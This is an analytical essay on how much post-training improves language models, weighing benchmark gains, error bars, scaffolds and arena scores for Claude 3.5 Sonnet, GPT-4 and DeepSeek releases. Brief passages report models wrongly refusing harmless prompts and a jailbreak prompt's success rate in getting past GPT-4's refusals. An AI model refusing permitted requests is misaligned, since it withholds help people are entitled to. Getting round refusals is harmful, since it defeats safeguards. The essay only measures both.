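A different set of 500 issues would have produced somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. The standard error then measures how far a score typically falls from the one the model would get on the whole pool. For a score p on n independent tasks, each either passed or failed, it is

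SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the June model this gives √(0.334 × 0.666/500), or 2.1 percentage points, and for the October model 2.2 points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(2.11² + 2.24²) ≈ 3.1 points

The 95% confidence interval for the gain (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 10 to 22 points, so chance in which issues were selected is very unlikely to explain the whole gain.

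This calculation is too cautious in one respect, because it treats the two models' results as independent even though both attempted the same issues. The June model solved 167 issues and the October model solved 245. If their successes were independent, the October model would have failed about 85 of the 167 issues that the June model solved. Two versions of one model almost certainly agree more often than that, because an issue that is easy for one is usually easy for the other.

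Comparing the models issue by issue takes this agreement into account. Let b be the number of issues that only the October model solves, and c the number that only the June model solves. Issues that both solve or both fail don't contribute to the difference. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

b − c is 78 whatever the overlap. If the two models' results were independent, c would be about 85 and b about 163, and the formula would again give 3.1 points. If the October model failed only 20 of the issues its predecessor had solved, b would be 98, the standard error would fall to 2.1 points, and the confidence interval would narrow to about 12 to 20 points. The 20 is an illustration, since Anthropic's tables give only totals, not results for each issue.

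Other features of a test can make the usual standard error too small. Issues from the same project may resemble each other, so 500 issues may contain less information than 500 unrelated ones. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the similarity between questions on the same passage tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing in which typical testing methods gave standard errors 40–60% too small. If the standard error of 3.1 points were half the true value, the interval for the gain would run from about 4 to 28 points, which is still above zero but very wide.

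Randomness in the model's answers adds further variation. *evalci* (2026) notes that one model's score can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Testing each model several times on every task and averaging the results reduces this variation. In an example from Miller where task difficulty is evenly spread, two attempts per task cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of tasks remains a source of error.

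### What the scaffold contributed

These intervals don't account for differences in the scaffold. Anthropic's simple scaffold gave the model a prompt with a suggested approach, a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing and editing files. The model worked until it judged that it had finished or exceeded its 200,000-token limit.

Anthropic put a great deal of work into the tools, testing how models might misunderstand the instructions and rewriting those instructions to prevent it. For example, models sometimes lost track of which folder they were in, so the editing tool accepted only full file paths.

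The June model apparently used this scaffold too, although Anthropic describes it as "optimized for updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet". In a caption to its SWE-bench Verified scores, Anthropic states that all of them used the scaffold. The rise from 33.4% to 49.0% therefore doesn't seem to come from giving only the new model a better scaffold.

A shared scaffold can still favour one of the models. In the notation of the first section, Anthropic measured f(B, P₂, T₂) − f(B, P₁, T₂), where T₂ is a set of conditions designed for the model with post-training P₂. The June model might have done better with instructions written to prevent its own mistakes. Scaffolds don't affect all models equally. When METR ran five models on the same tasks in two testing systems, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in the older one, but the three Claude models did not. A more convincing comparison of the two Sonnets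 would test both on several scaffolds, including one tuned for the June model.

Scores from other sources show how much the choice of scaffold could matter. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, records 38% for the October model in a single run with a different agent. The AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* lists 53% for the same model. These scores differ by 15 points, almost as much as the gain between the two releases. Comparing Anthropic's June score with HAL's October score would reduce the gain to 4.6 points, while using the 53% score would increase it to 19.6.

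HAL's and Anthropic's runs probably differed in token use as well as scaffold. HAL's run cost $67, or about 13 cents an issue. That buys roughly 45,000 tokens at the model's price of $3 per million input tokens, whereas Anthropic reports that many of its successful runs used more than 100,000. HAL doesn't list the June model, so its results can't show whether the revision would have gained less with a cheaper agent.

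Anthropic also tested both models on an older internal coding test, which requires the model to fix a bug or add a feature to an open-source project. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* described this test in June 2024. The June model solved 64% of the problems, and the October model solved 78%. Anthropic devised the test before it released the October model, so it is less likely to have designed the test around that model's strengths. It seems reasonable to conclude that the improvement in coding was real, but that the 15.6-point gain was measured under conditions that suited the October model.

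### Where the gain was large and where it was small

Anthropic's other scores are below, with AIME scored on single answers. The last column gives the share of the June model's failures that the revision removed.

| Test | June | October | Change in points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 33.4% | 49.0% | +15.6 | 23% |
| Internal coding test | 64% | 78% | +14 | 39% |
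| TAU-bench, airline (customer service) | 36.0% | 46.0% | +10.0 | 16% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 71.1% | 78.3% | +7.2 | 25% |
| TAU-bench, retail (customer service) | 62.6% | 69.2% | +6.6 | 18% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 9.6% | 16.0% | +6.4 | 7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 59.4% | 65.0% | +5.6 | 14% |
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 | 12% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.8% | 90.2% | +2.4 | 20% |
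| HumanEval (short programs) | 92.0% | 93.7% | +1.7 | 21% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 93.1% | 93.2% | +0.1 | 1% |
| DocVQA (reading documents) | 95.2% | 94.2% | −1.0 | −21% |

Measured in points, the largest gains are on tasks that take many steps and require tools. This pattern is less clear in the last column, because the revision removed about as large a share of failures on MATH, which needs no tools, as on SWE-bench Verified. The share is similar on HumanEval, but that test has only 164 problems, so the gain is about three more correct programs and could easily be chance. The MATH gain is much less likely to be chance because the test has 5,000 problems. The standard error of the difference is only 0.9 points, even if the two models' results are treated as independent.

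For most of the older benchmarks, the June model's scores in the October table exactly match those Anthropic published in June. Anthropic probably copied them, so any change in its testing code over those four months could have affected the comparison. SWE-bench Verified and TAU-bench were new to Anthropic's tests in October, so it had to test the June model afresh on both. The headline gain is therefore less likely to reflect changes in testing code than most of the other gains.

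Independent results support some of these gains better than others. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)*.

| Test | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleBench (conceptual reasoning) | 28% | 41% |
| WeirdML (machine-learning programming) | 31% | 40% |
| MATH, hardest level | 52% | 57% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | 7% | 8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 54% | 55% |
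| METR time horizon | 11 min 24 s | 20 min 31 s |

The later Sonnet gained 13 points on SimpleBench, nearly as much as it gained on SWE-bench Verified. SimpleBench involves no software engineering, so the improvement evidently wasn't confined to coding. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI lists a gain of one point, while Anthropic reported 5.6. The test has only 198 questions, so the standard error of an unpaired difference is nearly five points. Both results are consistent with a modest improvement or none, and neither is good evidence that post-training added much scientific knowledge.

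METR's time horizon rose by a factor of 1.8 from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the second. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used the same basic scaffold for most models and ran each about eight times on every task, so this comparison is better controlled than one between published benchmark scores. The ratio between the two Sonnets is also more reliable than either horizon alone. The uncertainty in a single model's horizon is often a factor of two in either direction (METR, 2026), which is larger than the gain, but the errors for different models are highly correlated because an unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon.

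The revision also changed behaviour that these scores don't measure. In Anthropic's tests on real user prompts, the October model correctly refused 89.2% of toxic requests, down from 96.4%, and wrongly refused 5.3% of harmless ones, down from 11.0%. But on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, wrongful refusals rose from 1.7% to 4.3%.

People who chatted with both models preferred the October model in 61% of comparisons on working with documents but only 52% on coding. Much of its improvement in coding was apparently in work that a short conversation doesn't test.

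### How the later verdict on SWE-bench Verified affects the comparison

OpenAI, which had created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 issues that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each issue, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the issue never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for extra features that the model had no reason to add.

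These faults probably made the gain between the two Sonnets look smaller than it was. A test that rejects correct solutions tends to fail both models, lowering both scores and narrowing the gap. If neither model solved any of the 82 faulty issues, their scores on the other 418 would be 40.0% and 58.6%, a gain of 18.7 points instead of 15.6. The faults matter much more for recent models, because the best scores were around 80% by early 2026 and faulty issues could account for most of the remaining failures.

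OpenAI also objected that models had seen the answers in training, which could have increased the gain. The issues and their fixes are public, and OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce some of the fixes or the exact wording of the problems, but it did not test either Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic gives both Sonnets a knowledge cutoff of April 2024, and if they share a base, pretraining exposed them to the same fixes. That exposure would have raised both scores and had less effect on the difference between them.

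Post-training aimed at the benchmark is a more serious concern. Between the two Sonnet releases, OpenAI published the 500 selected issues, so only the October model could have been trained to target that selection. There is no direct evidence that Anthropic did this, and merely learning the answers to SWE-bench Verified would not easily explain the October model's gains on SimpleBench and in METR's tests.

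## Choosing the starting point in the GPT-4 series

Outsiders seldom get to test a closed model as it stood before post-training, but METR did so with GPT-4. There are therefore two possible starting points for measuring what post-training added to GPT-4: the raw base model and the first public release, of March 2023. Let P₀ stand for no post-training, P₁ for the post-training behind the March release, and P₂ for that behind the June 2023 update. With the base B and the test conditions held fixed,

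f(B, P₂) − f(B, P₀) = [f(B, P₁) − f(B, P₀)] + [f(B, P₂) − f(B, P₁)]

The left side is post-training's total contribution by June 2023. Comparing the two public releases measures only the last bracket, which could be small or negative even when the total is large.

### METR's test of the base model and the releases

METR published its experiment in March 2024. It wanted to know how much more capable a model could become after a safety evaluation if the developer kept improving it, or if someone stole the weights and improved it. METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, some its own and some from public benchmarks, and believed that none had appeared in the models' pretraining data.

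| Category | Families | Tasks | Share of the score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering and reasoning | 4 | 151 | 61% | Answering graduate science questions with web access |
| Coding and computer systems | 6 | 41 | 36% | Repairing a faulty server |
| Cybersecurity | 1 | 2 | 2% | Solving a beginner's hacking exercise |
| AI research and development | 1 | 1 | 1% | Fine-tuning an image classifier |

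METR ran each task three times in families with fewer than ten tasks, which tripled the weight of those families. It allowed 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what it thought an efficient solution would need. The agents' success rates had levelled off by that point, so a larger budget would probably have made little difference.

METR compared the base model (gpt-4-base) with the March and June releases (gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613) using the same simple scaffold, which searched the model's text for commands, ran them in Bash or Python, and returned the output. For the base model, METR added a demonstration of an agent at work to the prompt, because a base model has not been trained to act as one.

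The base model succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks and the June release on 30±6% (95% confidence intervals). METR reports a gain of 26 points, though these rounded figures imply 25. If the two results are independent, the interval for the gain runs from about 20 to 32 points, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

METR compares this gain with the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate agent. That replacement changed the post-training as well as the base, so it doesn't show what a better base contributes by itself. METR also developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may have exaggerated the difference between the two models.

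METR plotted the March release's result on a chart but did not state it as a number. The 26 points therefore cover both brackets in the formula, and METR's stated figures don't show how much of the gain came between March and June. Anyone who cites 26 points as the gain from revising GPT-4 is also counting work that OpenAI did before it first released the model.

### How far to trust the 26 points

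METR spent only a day or two improving the prompt for the base model, and thinks that more work would probably have raised its score. Much of the gain from post-training may therefore be elicitation, or getting the model to use abilities it already had. The base model's low score also supports this explanation. GPQA questions make up 20% of the total and normally have four possible answers. If METR kept that format, random guessing on GPQA alone would have earned five points overall, as many as the base model earned on everything. It seems likely that the base model often failed to submit a usable answer.

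The choice of tasks probably enlarged the gain too. METR picked tasks that it expected to be moderately difficult for its agents. For some task families, it first tried a few tasks with an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, and kept the family only if that agent succeeded at least once. This selection leaves out tasks that no agent can solve. If METR had given such tasks half the total weight, the scores would have been 2.5% and 15%, and the gain would have halved. METR's guide to evaluating autonomous AI repeats the warning that the difficulty of the tasks may suit the best GPT-4 agents too well.

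After measuring the effect of OpenAI's post-training, METR made its own attempt to improve the June release. It switched to OpenAI's chat format, added tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning, and adjusted the prompts. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, picked the best one. The success rate rose from 30±6% to 38±6%, an increase METR describes as not statistically significant.

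METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent. The result is compatible with no gain, but also with a gain of about 16 points, so it is weak evidence that such work achieves little. METR also had no access to the weights and could fine-tune only through OpenAI's API, which offered supervised training but no reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own staff didn't have these limits, so the experiment is better evidence of what outsiders could add to a finished GPT-4 in early 2024 than of what another round of post-training could add.

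The right starting point depends on the question. Someone worried about the theft of a base model needs to know the gain from P₀, because the thief would have to do all the post-training. The gain from P₁ is the one to use for predicting how much a released model will improve before its developer pretrains a new base model.

### Schulman's hundred points

The best-known estimate that starts from the public release comes from Patel's May 2024 interview with Schulman. Patel asked whether post-training explained all of the then-current GPT-4's 100-point lead over the original. Schulman answered that "most of that is post-training." He added that the various improvements together amounted to a good "effective compute increase", meaning they had a similar effect to training with more computing power.

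The figure of 100 came from Patel, who didn't name the two versions he was comparing. Schulman said OpenAI was about to release the Model Spec, its guidelines for how its models should behave. OpenAI published it on 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, so "the current GPT-4" was probably the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The arena scores below come from Chiang and colleagues (December), Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* (March) and the leaderboard of 8 May.

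| Release | December 2023 | March 2024 | 8 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1201 | 1185 | 1189 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1152 | 1158 | 1165 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 1217 | 1251 | 1252 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | not yet released | 1248 | 1246 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | not yet released | not yet released | 1258 |

On 8 May the newest GPT-4 Turbo led the original GPT-4 by 69 points, not 100. It led the June 2023 version by 93, so Patel may have taken the lower of the two older scores as his starting point. The expected share of votes is 60% for a 69-point lead and 63% for a 93-point lead. GPT-4o entered the leaderboard a week later at 1289, 100 points above the original, but it had probably not come out when the two men spoke.

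None of these comparisons isolates post-training, because GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each probably had a new base.

Almost all of the gain came at the one step where the base probably changed. On 8 May, the first GPT-4 Turbo scored 87 points above the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The score then fell 6 points with the second version of Turbo and rose 12 with the third. This doesn't refute Schulman, because a new base has to be post-trained afresh, and OpenAI had learned a good deal from users by then. But the public scores alone aren't enough to infer that most of the gain came from post-training.

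Schulman was in a much better position to judge than any outsider. As head of post-training, he must have known which releases shared a base, and he could have seen internal comparisons that OpenAI never published. But he was giving a quick answer to a leading question about his own team's work, and he offered no figures. Later in the interview, he said that OpenAI had made "a lot of progress on both sides, pre-training and post-training" in what people prefer. That is consistent with his answer of "most", but it doesn't show how large the rest was.

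To check Schulman's claim, OpenAI would have to apply its 2024 post-training to the original GPT-4 base and enter the resulting model in the arena. It has not published such a test. His answer is good evidence that post-training mattered a great deal to GPT-4's arena score, but it doesn't reliably show how many points it added.

### The arena score of one unchanged model

The original GPT-4's scores show how far the arena's scale can move over time. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023), from LMSYS, the research group that ran the platform, gave GPT-4 a score of 1274 on votes up to 8 May 2023. Six weeks later, the score was 1227 in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023). Both figures are for the March release, since the arena didn't switch to the June version until 27 June. By May 2024 that release's score had fallen to 1189.

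GPT-4's score fell 85 points in a year although the model had not changed, and this drop was larger than GPT-4 Turbo's lead over it. During that year, the platform added dozens of models and replaced its original Elo calculation, which gives recent votes more weight, with the Bradley-Terry fit. Comparing GPT-4's first score with GPT-4 Turbo's score from May 2024 would wrongly suggest that the model had become 16 points worse.

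Even the gap between two models on one leaderboard can change as votes come in. GPT-4 Turbo led the original GPT-4 by 16 points in December 2023, when Turbo had about 7,000 votes, and by 66 points in March 2024. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a change with that many votes, so the mix of opponents or voters probably mattered too.

The two 2023 releases of GPT-4 are the only pair in the table with reasonable evidence of a shared base, and the newer one scored lower, by 49 points in December 2023. Chiang and colleagues found this surprising and offered possible explanations. The people using the arena, or the prompts they wrote, might have changed after the switch in June. The arena had also stopped collecting votes on the March release by then, so that release was never compared with later models. Or voters might simply have preferred the March release.

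They put the March release back online to find out, and its first 1,000 new votes gave similar results. By March 2024 it had more than 33,000 votes in total and the June release had almost 52,000. The gap had shrunk to 27 points, which is far too large to be chance with so many votes. So part of the original gap probably came from when people voted, but most voters who expressed a preference do seem to have liked the earlier version better.

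The arena score fell by about 24 points, on May 2024 figures, at the one step in the series where post-training is probably the only thing that changed. This is compatible with Schulman's account, because the June update was an early one and OpenAI may not have been trying to please arena voters. But the drop shows that new post-training doesn't always raise an arena score. GPT-3.5 Turbo's November 2023 version also scored well below its June version, although there is no public confirmation that the two share a base model.

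### What changed between March and June 2023

People had already argued publicly about the same two GPT-4 releases in the summer of 2023, when many users were convinced that the model had become worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on identical prompts. They published results on four kinds of task in July and later added more. The GPT-4 results include the following.

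| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising primes, all 500 numbers prime | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Telling primes from composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers, step-by-step prompt | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting happy numbers, plain prompt | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Programming problems, answers submitted as written | 52% | 10% |
| Programming problems, extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
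| Questions answered by searching Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The prime-number result attracted the most attention. Chen and colleagues asked the model whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. The March version wrote out some working, and its answers averaged 821 characters. The June version usually just answered "No", and its answers averaged under four characters.

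In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that every number in that test was prime. A model that always answers "yes" would score 100% and one that always answers "no" would score zero, though neither can recognise a prime. Narayanan and Kapoor ran the same test on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction.

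The March version showed little real working either. In one answer, it listed the primes to try as divisors of 19,997 and then said, without doing any division, that none of them worked. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and that OpenAI's update had only changed which answer GPT-4 guessed.

The later version of the study, which includes composites, partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The June version of GPT-4 scored 51.1%, about what guessing would give if half the numbers are prime. But the March version scored 84.0%, which is too high for a model that calls everything prime. The choice of composites may explain the difference, because Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30. This excluded easy cases, such as even numbers, which the March version may have been able to reject even if it couldn't reject harder ones.

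The programming test shows even more clearly how one detail can reverse a result. Chen and colleagues took 50 recent problems from the "easy" section of LeetCode, a site for practising programming, asked for the code alone, and sent each answer to the site's automatic judge. The June version usually put formatting marks around its code, which made the answer invalid as a program. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test had not evaluated whether the code was correct. The judge did run tests on it, but a correct program with the extra marks failed just as a wrong one did.

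When Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text, the June version scored 18 points higher than the earlier version, rather than 42 points lower. With only 50 problems, that is nine more solutions and could still be chance, but there is no sign that the June version had become worse at programming. The extra text was still a real problem for users, because software that ran the model's answers directly would have stopped working.

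Formatting also helped the June version on another task. Chen and colleagues used an existing agent program that lets a model search Wikipedia to answer questions that need several facts. The score rose from 1.2% with the March version to 37.8% with the June version. The program accepts only replies in a set format, which the March version often failed to follow. In one example, the March version found the right answer, but the program couldn't read it. The higher score therefore doesn't show a proportional gain in knowledge.

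The drop in accuracy on happy numbers is harder to explain away. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually leads to 1. With a plain prompt, the June version was slightly better at counting them than the March version. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the March version's accuracy by 56.6 points but the June version's by only 3.2. The most likely reason is that the June version had stopped writing out its working when asked, as it had with the prime numbers. If so, it may still have been able to do the calculation, but no one has shown that a different prompt would have restored the lost accuracy.

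Other changes had more to do with GPT-4's willingness to answer than with its skill. The share of 1,506 opinion survey questions that it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. On 100 questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly, the share it answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, and the success rate of a well-known prompt for getting round such refusals fell from 78% to 31%. The refusals also became much shorter. These changes may help explain why arena voters preferred the March version, although neither study tested this.

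Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model gets its capabilities from pretraining, while fine-tuning mostly determines which of them it displays. On that view, a new release of the same base model should change behaviour a great deal and capability hardly at all. The results for GPT-4 fit this view, but they don't establish it. Anyone who assumes that post-training can't add or remove a capability will classify every difference between two such releases as a change in behaviour.

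Their narrower conclusion, that the study was no evidence of lost capability, is well supported for primes and code. The study didn't claim much more. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

### When nobody tested the first release

The starting point sometimes depends on which data exist. When Epoch AI compared the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, it could not find results for the March 2023 release of GPT-4 on three of its benchmarks. It instead used the June 2023 version for GPQA Diamond and the hardest MATH problems, and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo for a set of mock AIME problems. Epoch AI describes the resulting gains as a loose lower bound on the true gains, reasoning that the later versions were better than the original.

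That is a safe assumption for GPT-4 Turbo, but less so for the June version. If the June version wrote out less of its working, it may have scored lower on hard mathematics than the March version would have, and the measured gain to GPT-5 would be too large. Testing the March snapshot on the same problems, with a prompt that got both versions to show their working, would have settled the question.

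## Using open-weight releases with a documented base

If a developer publishes the weights of two releases, outsiders can choose the test conditions and give both models the same prompts, scaffold and token limit. They can also repeat the test years later, by which time a company might have withdrawn a closed snapshot. A training report adds the length of each training stage, which helps show whether mid-training took place.

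Even when the base is published, comparing releases leaves much uncontrolled. Few developers release their post-training data, although Ettinger and colleagues did so for Olmo 3. The data often come from distillation, which trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. If the stronger model has a different base, the revision can acquire some of what that model learned in pretraining. The difference f(B, P₂) − f(B, P₁) is still the effect of the new post-training, but part of that effect depends on a second pretraining run. Comparing the weights won't reveal this, because the weights contain no record of where the training examples came from.

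### DeepSeek-V3 and its March 2025 revision

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and replaced it on 24 March 2025 with a revision called DeepSeek-V3-0324. DeepSeek's *更新日志* (2026), its running change log, lists four gains:

- from 75.9% to 81.2% on MMLU-Pro
- from 59.1% to 68.4% on GPQA
- from 39.6% to 59.4% on AIME
- from 39.2% to 49.2% on LiveCodeBench, a test built from programming-contest problems

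The evidence for a shared base is good, though partly second-hand. The English release note from DeepSeek (2025) doesn't mention the base. In its model card, DeepSeek states only that the two models have exactly the same structure, which would also be true after further mid-training. A passage on the Chinese blog 苏米, apparently reproduced from DeepSeek's Chinese announcement, says that both releases use the same base model and that DeepSeek improved only the post-training. It adds that anyone running the model privately needs to replace only the weights and one configuration file, a detail more likely to come from the developer than from a blogger. The tests of Zhu and colleagues could confirm from the weights that the two models are related, but could not rule out mid-training between the releases.

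Much of the new post-training came from R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to 苏米, DeepSeek borrowed reinforcement learning techniques from R1's training, which greatly improved results on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek also aligned the revision's Chinese writing with R1's style, according to the model card.

However, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes how DeepSeek had already distilled reasoning ability from a model in the R1 series into the December version. V3 acquired that model's patterns of checking and reconsidering its work, while DeepSeek kept control of the length and style of its answers. The two releases differ in how much DeepSeek used R1, or in how it did so, so the 19.8-point gain on AIME probably understates the total contribution of R1's methods to V3-0324.

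Distillation also makes post-training look as if it took less compute than it did. The 5,000 GPU hours that DeepSeek gives for V3's post-training presumably exclude the compute used to train the R1 model that supplied the reasoning. A company with no such model would have to train one or use somebody else's. In this case, distillation probably didn't bring in much knowledge from another pretraining run, because DeepSeek trained the released version of R1 from V3's own base.

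### How far to trust the four gains

The AIME has 30 problems a year, so a gain of 19.8 points is about six problems. Neither score corresponds to a whole number of problems, which suggests that DeepSeek averaged several attempts. The smallest number of attempts that produces both scores is 16 per problem, with 190 correct answers out of 480 for the December version and 285 for the March version. The technical report gives the December version 39.2% on AIME 2024, which would be 188 correct answers. DeepSeek may therefore have rerun the December version before publishing the comparison, with almost the same result.

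Extra attempts don't make up for the small number of problems. Treating the two results as independent single attempts gives a standard error of nearly 13 points for the difference. The true standard error is lower, but the gain could easily have been 10 or 30 points on a different year's AIME.

The smallest of the four gains, 5.3 points on MMLU-Pro, is the most certain, because the benchmark has about 12,000 questions and the standard error of the gain is only about half a point. The GPQA gain amounts to 18 questions, a little under two standard errors if the results are independent. LiveCodeBench scores depend on the period the problems come from, because its organisers keep adding problems. DeepSeek named the period when it reported results for a December 2024 revision of an earlier model, but not for the March comparison. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V3-0324* (2025), a catalogue page that repeats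 all four gains, notes that DeepSeek has not supplied its benchmarking methodology.

Outsiders who repeat the tests have to match the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token. DeepSeek considers 0.3 the most suitable value for V3-0324, and its API converts whatever value a user requests:

- T_model = 0.3 × T_API, if T_API is between 0 and 1
- T_model = T_API − 0.7, if T_API is above 1 and no more than 2

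A request for a temperature of 1.0 through the API therefore runs the model at 0.3. Someone who downloads the weights and sets the temperature to 1.0 will get much more random answers. If one version were tested through the API and the other from the weights, both set to 1.0, part of the gap between their results would come from this difference in randomness.

An independent coding test supports the claim of improvement. Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-0324*, quotes Paul Gauthier, who wrote the coding tool Aider, as reporting that the revision scored 55% on Aider's polyglot benchmark, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Gauthier called this a significant improvement on the previous version but didn't give the size of the change. He ranked the revision second among models that don't write out long reasoning, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score is also close to the 57.0%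 that DeepSeek lists on this test for the original R1, whose methods the revision borrowed.

### Whether longer answers explain the gain

A model that writes out more of its working can often solve harder problems, and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks tends to lengthen answers. Part of V3-0324's 19.8-point gain on AIME may therefore come from longer answers. DeepSeek mentions more detailed output when the model compiles reports from web searches, but it does not report answer lengths for the benchmark tests in its release notes or model card, so readers cannot estimate from these documents how much of the gain came from length.

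DeepSeek was more open about response length when it revised R1 in May 2025. The score on AIME 2025 rose from 70.0% to 87.5%, and DeepSeek noted that the new version used more tokens than the old one on complex problems. Part of the improvement therefore came from spending more computing time on hard questions. The change log doesn't show how the old version would have scored with the same number of tokens.

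Because the weights of V3 and V3-0324 are public, anyone with enough hardware could test whether V3-0324 scores higher on the AIME because it writes more working or because its working is better. The tester would record how many tokens each version uses on the AIME, then prompt V3 to write about as much working as V3-0324. If most of the gap in scores closed, the revision had mainly taught the model to write more. If the gap stayed the same, the revision had probably improved the working. A smaller narrowing would be harder to interpret, since a prompt may lengthen an answer without adding useful steps.

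### DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 2026

DeepSeek is most explicit about a shared base in the case of V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters. It released a preview in April 2026 and the official version, V4-Flash-0731, on 31 July. In the change log, DeepSeek states that the two have the same structure and size and that it only redid the post-training. Both versions therefore share the V4 family's pretraining, which used more than 32 trillion tokens according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*.

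The official version gained most on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools. Its score rose from 61.8% to 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which sets command-line tasks, and from 39.4% to 54.2% on NL2Repo, which tests whether a model can build a software project from a written description. The preview of V4-Pro, a considerably larger model, scored lower on both, at 72.1% and 38.5%.

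The scaffold may account for some of this. DeepSeek ran the official version on the public coding-agent tests at the highest reasoning setting, in a minimal mode of its own scaffold, which it had not yet released. DeepSeek doesn't specify in the change log whether it retested the preview the same way.

The official version adds a speculative decoding module, according to the model card reproduced in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. The module drafts several tokens ahead, and the main network accepts or rejects them. This makes the model faster, which complicates comparisons of speed, but it shouldn't normally affect the quality of the model's answers.

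Independent results make it unlikely that the scaffold explains the whole improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, rated the preview at 1189 and the official version at 1559 on GDPval-AA. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* says this test compares models head-to-head on work from fields such as finance, law and healthcare. If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale, the official version should win about 89% of its comparisons with the preview. Longer answers are also an unlikely explanation, because The Decoder's *New Deepseek Flash model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna* reports that the official version used 12% fewer tokens than its predecessor.

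Artificial Analysis also ran AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge more directly than most benchmarks do. Both versions answered 37% of the questions correctly, while the hallucination rate fell by 11 points to 84%. The company's figures are consistent with this rate being the share of the remaining questions that a model answers wrongly instead of declining. On that definition, the approximate results per 100 questions were as follows.

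| Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, April 2026 | 37 | 60 | 3 | −23 |
| Official version, July 2026 | 37 | 53 | 10 | −16 |

The last column matches the index that Artificial Analysis reports, which rose by seven points although the model answered no more questions correctly. Someone who saw only the index could mistake the rise for a gain in knowledge, but the model had only declined to answer more often. Artificial Analysis connects the unchanged accuracy with the model's unchanged size. One would also expect the same accuracy from an unchanged base, since the network learns most of its facts in pretraining.

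DeepSeek released the official version of V4-Pro two weeks later. It scored 87.9% on Terminal-Bench, up from 72.1% for the preview, and 61.5% on NL2Repo, up from 38.5%. These gains are comparable to those of V4-Flash, but DeepSeek did not state in the change log that it redid only the post-training. The gains are therefore weaker evidence of what post-training contributed.

### Releases that change more than post-training

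DeepSeek-V3.1, released in August 2025, has a different base model from V3, although its name suggests another small revision. Before post-training, DeepSeek did much more mid-training and published the result as a separate base model. According to DeepSeek, extending the context to 32,000 tokens took 630 billion training tokens, ten times as many as before, and extending it to 128,000 took 209 billion. The total of 839 billion is about seven times the mid-training that the original V3 received.

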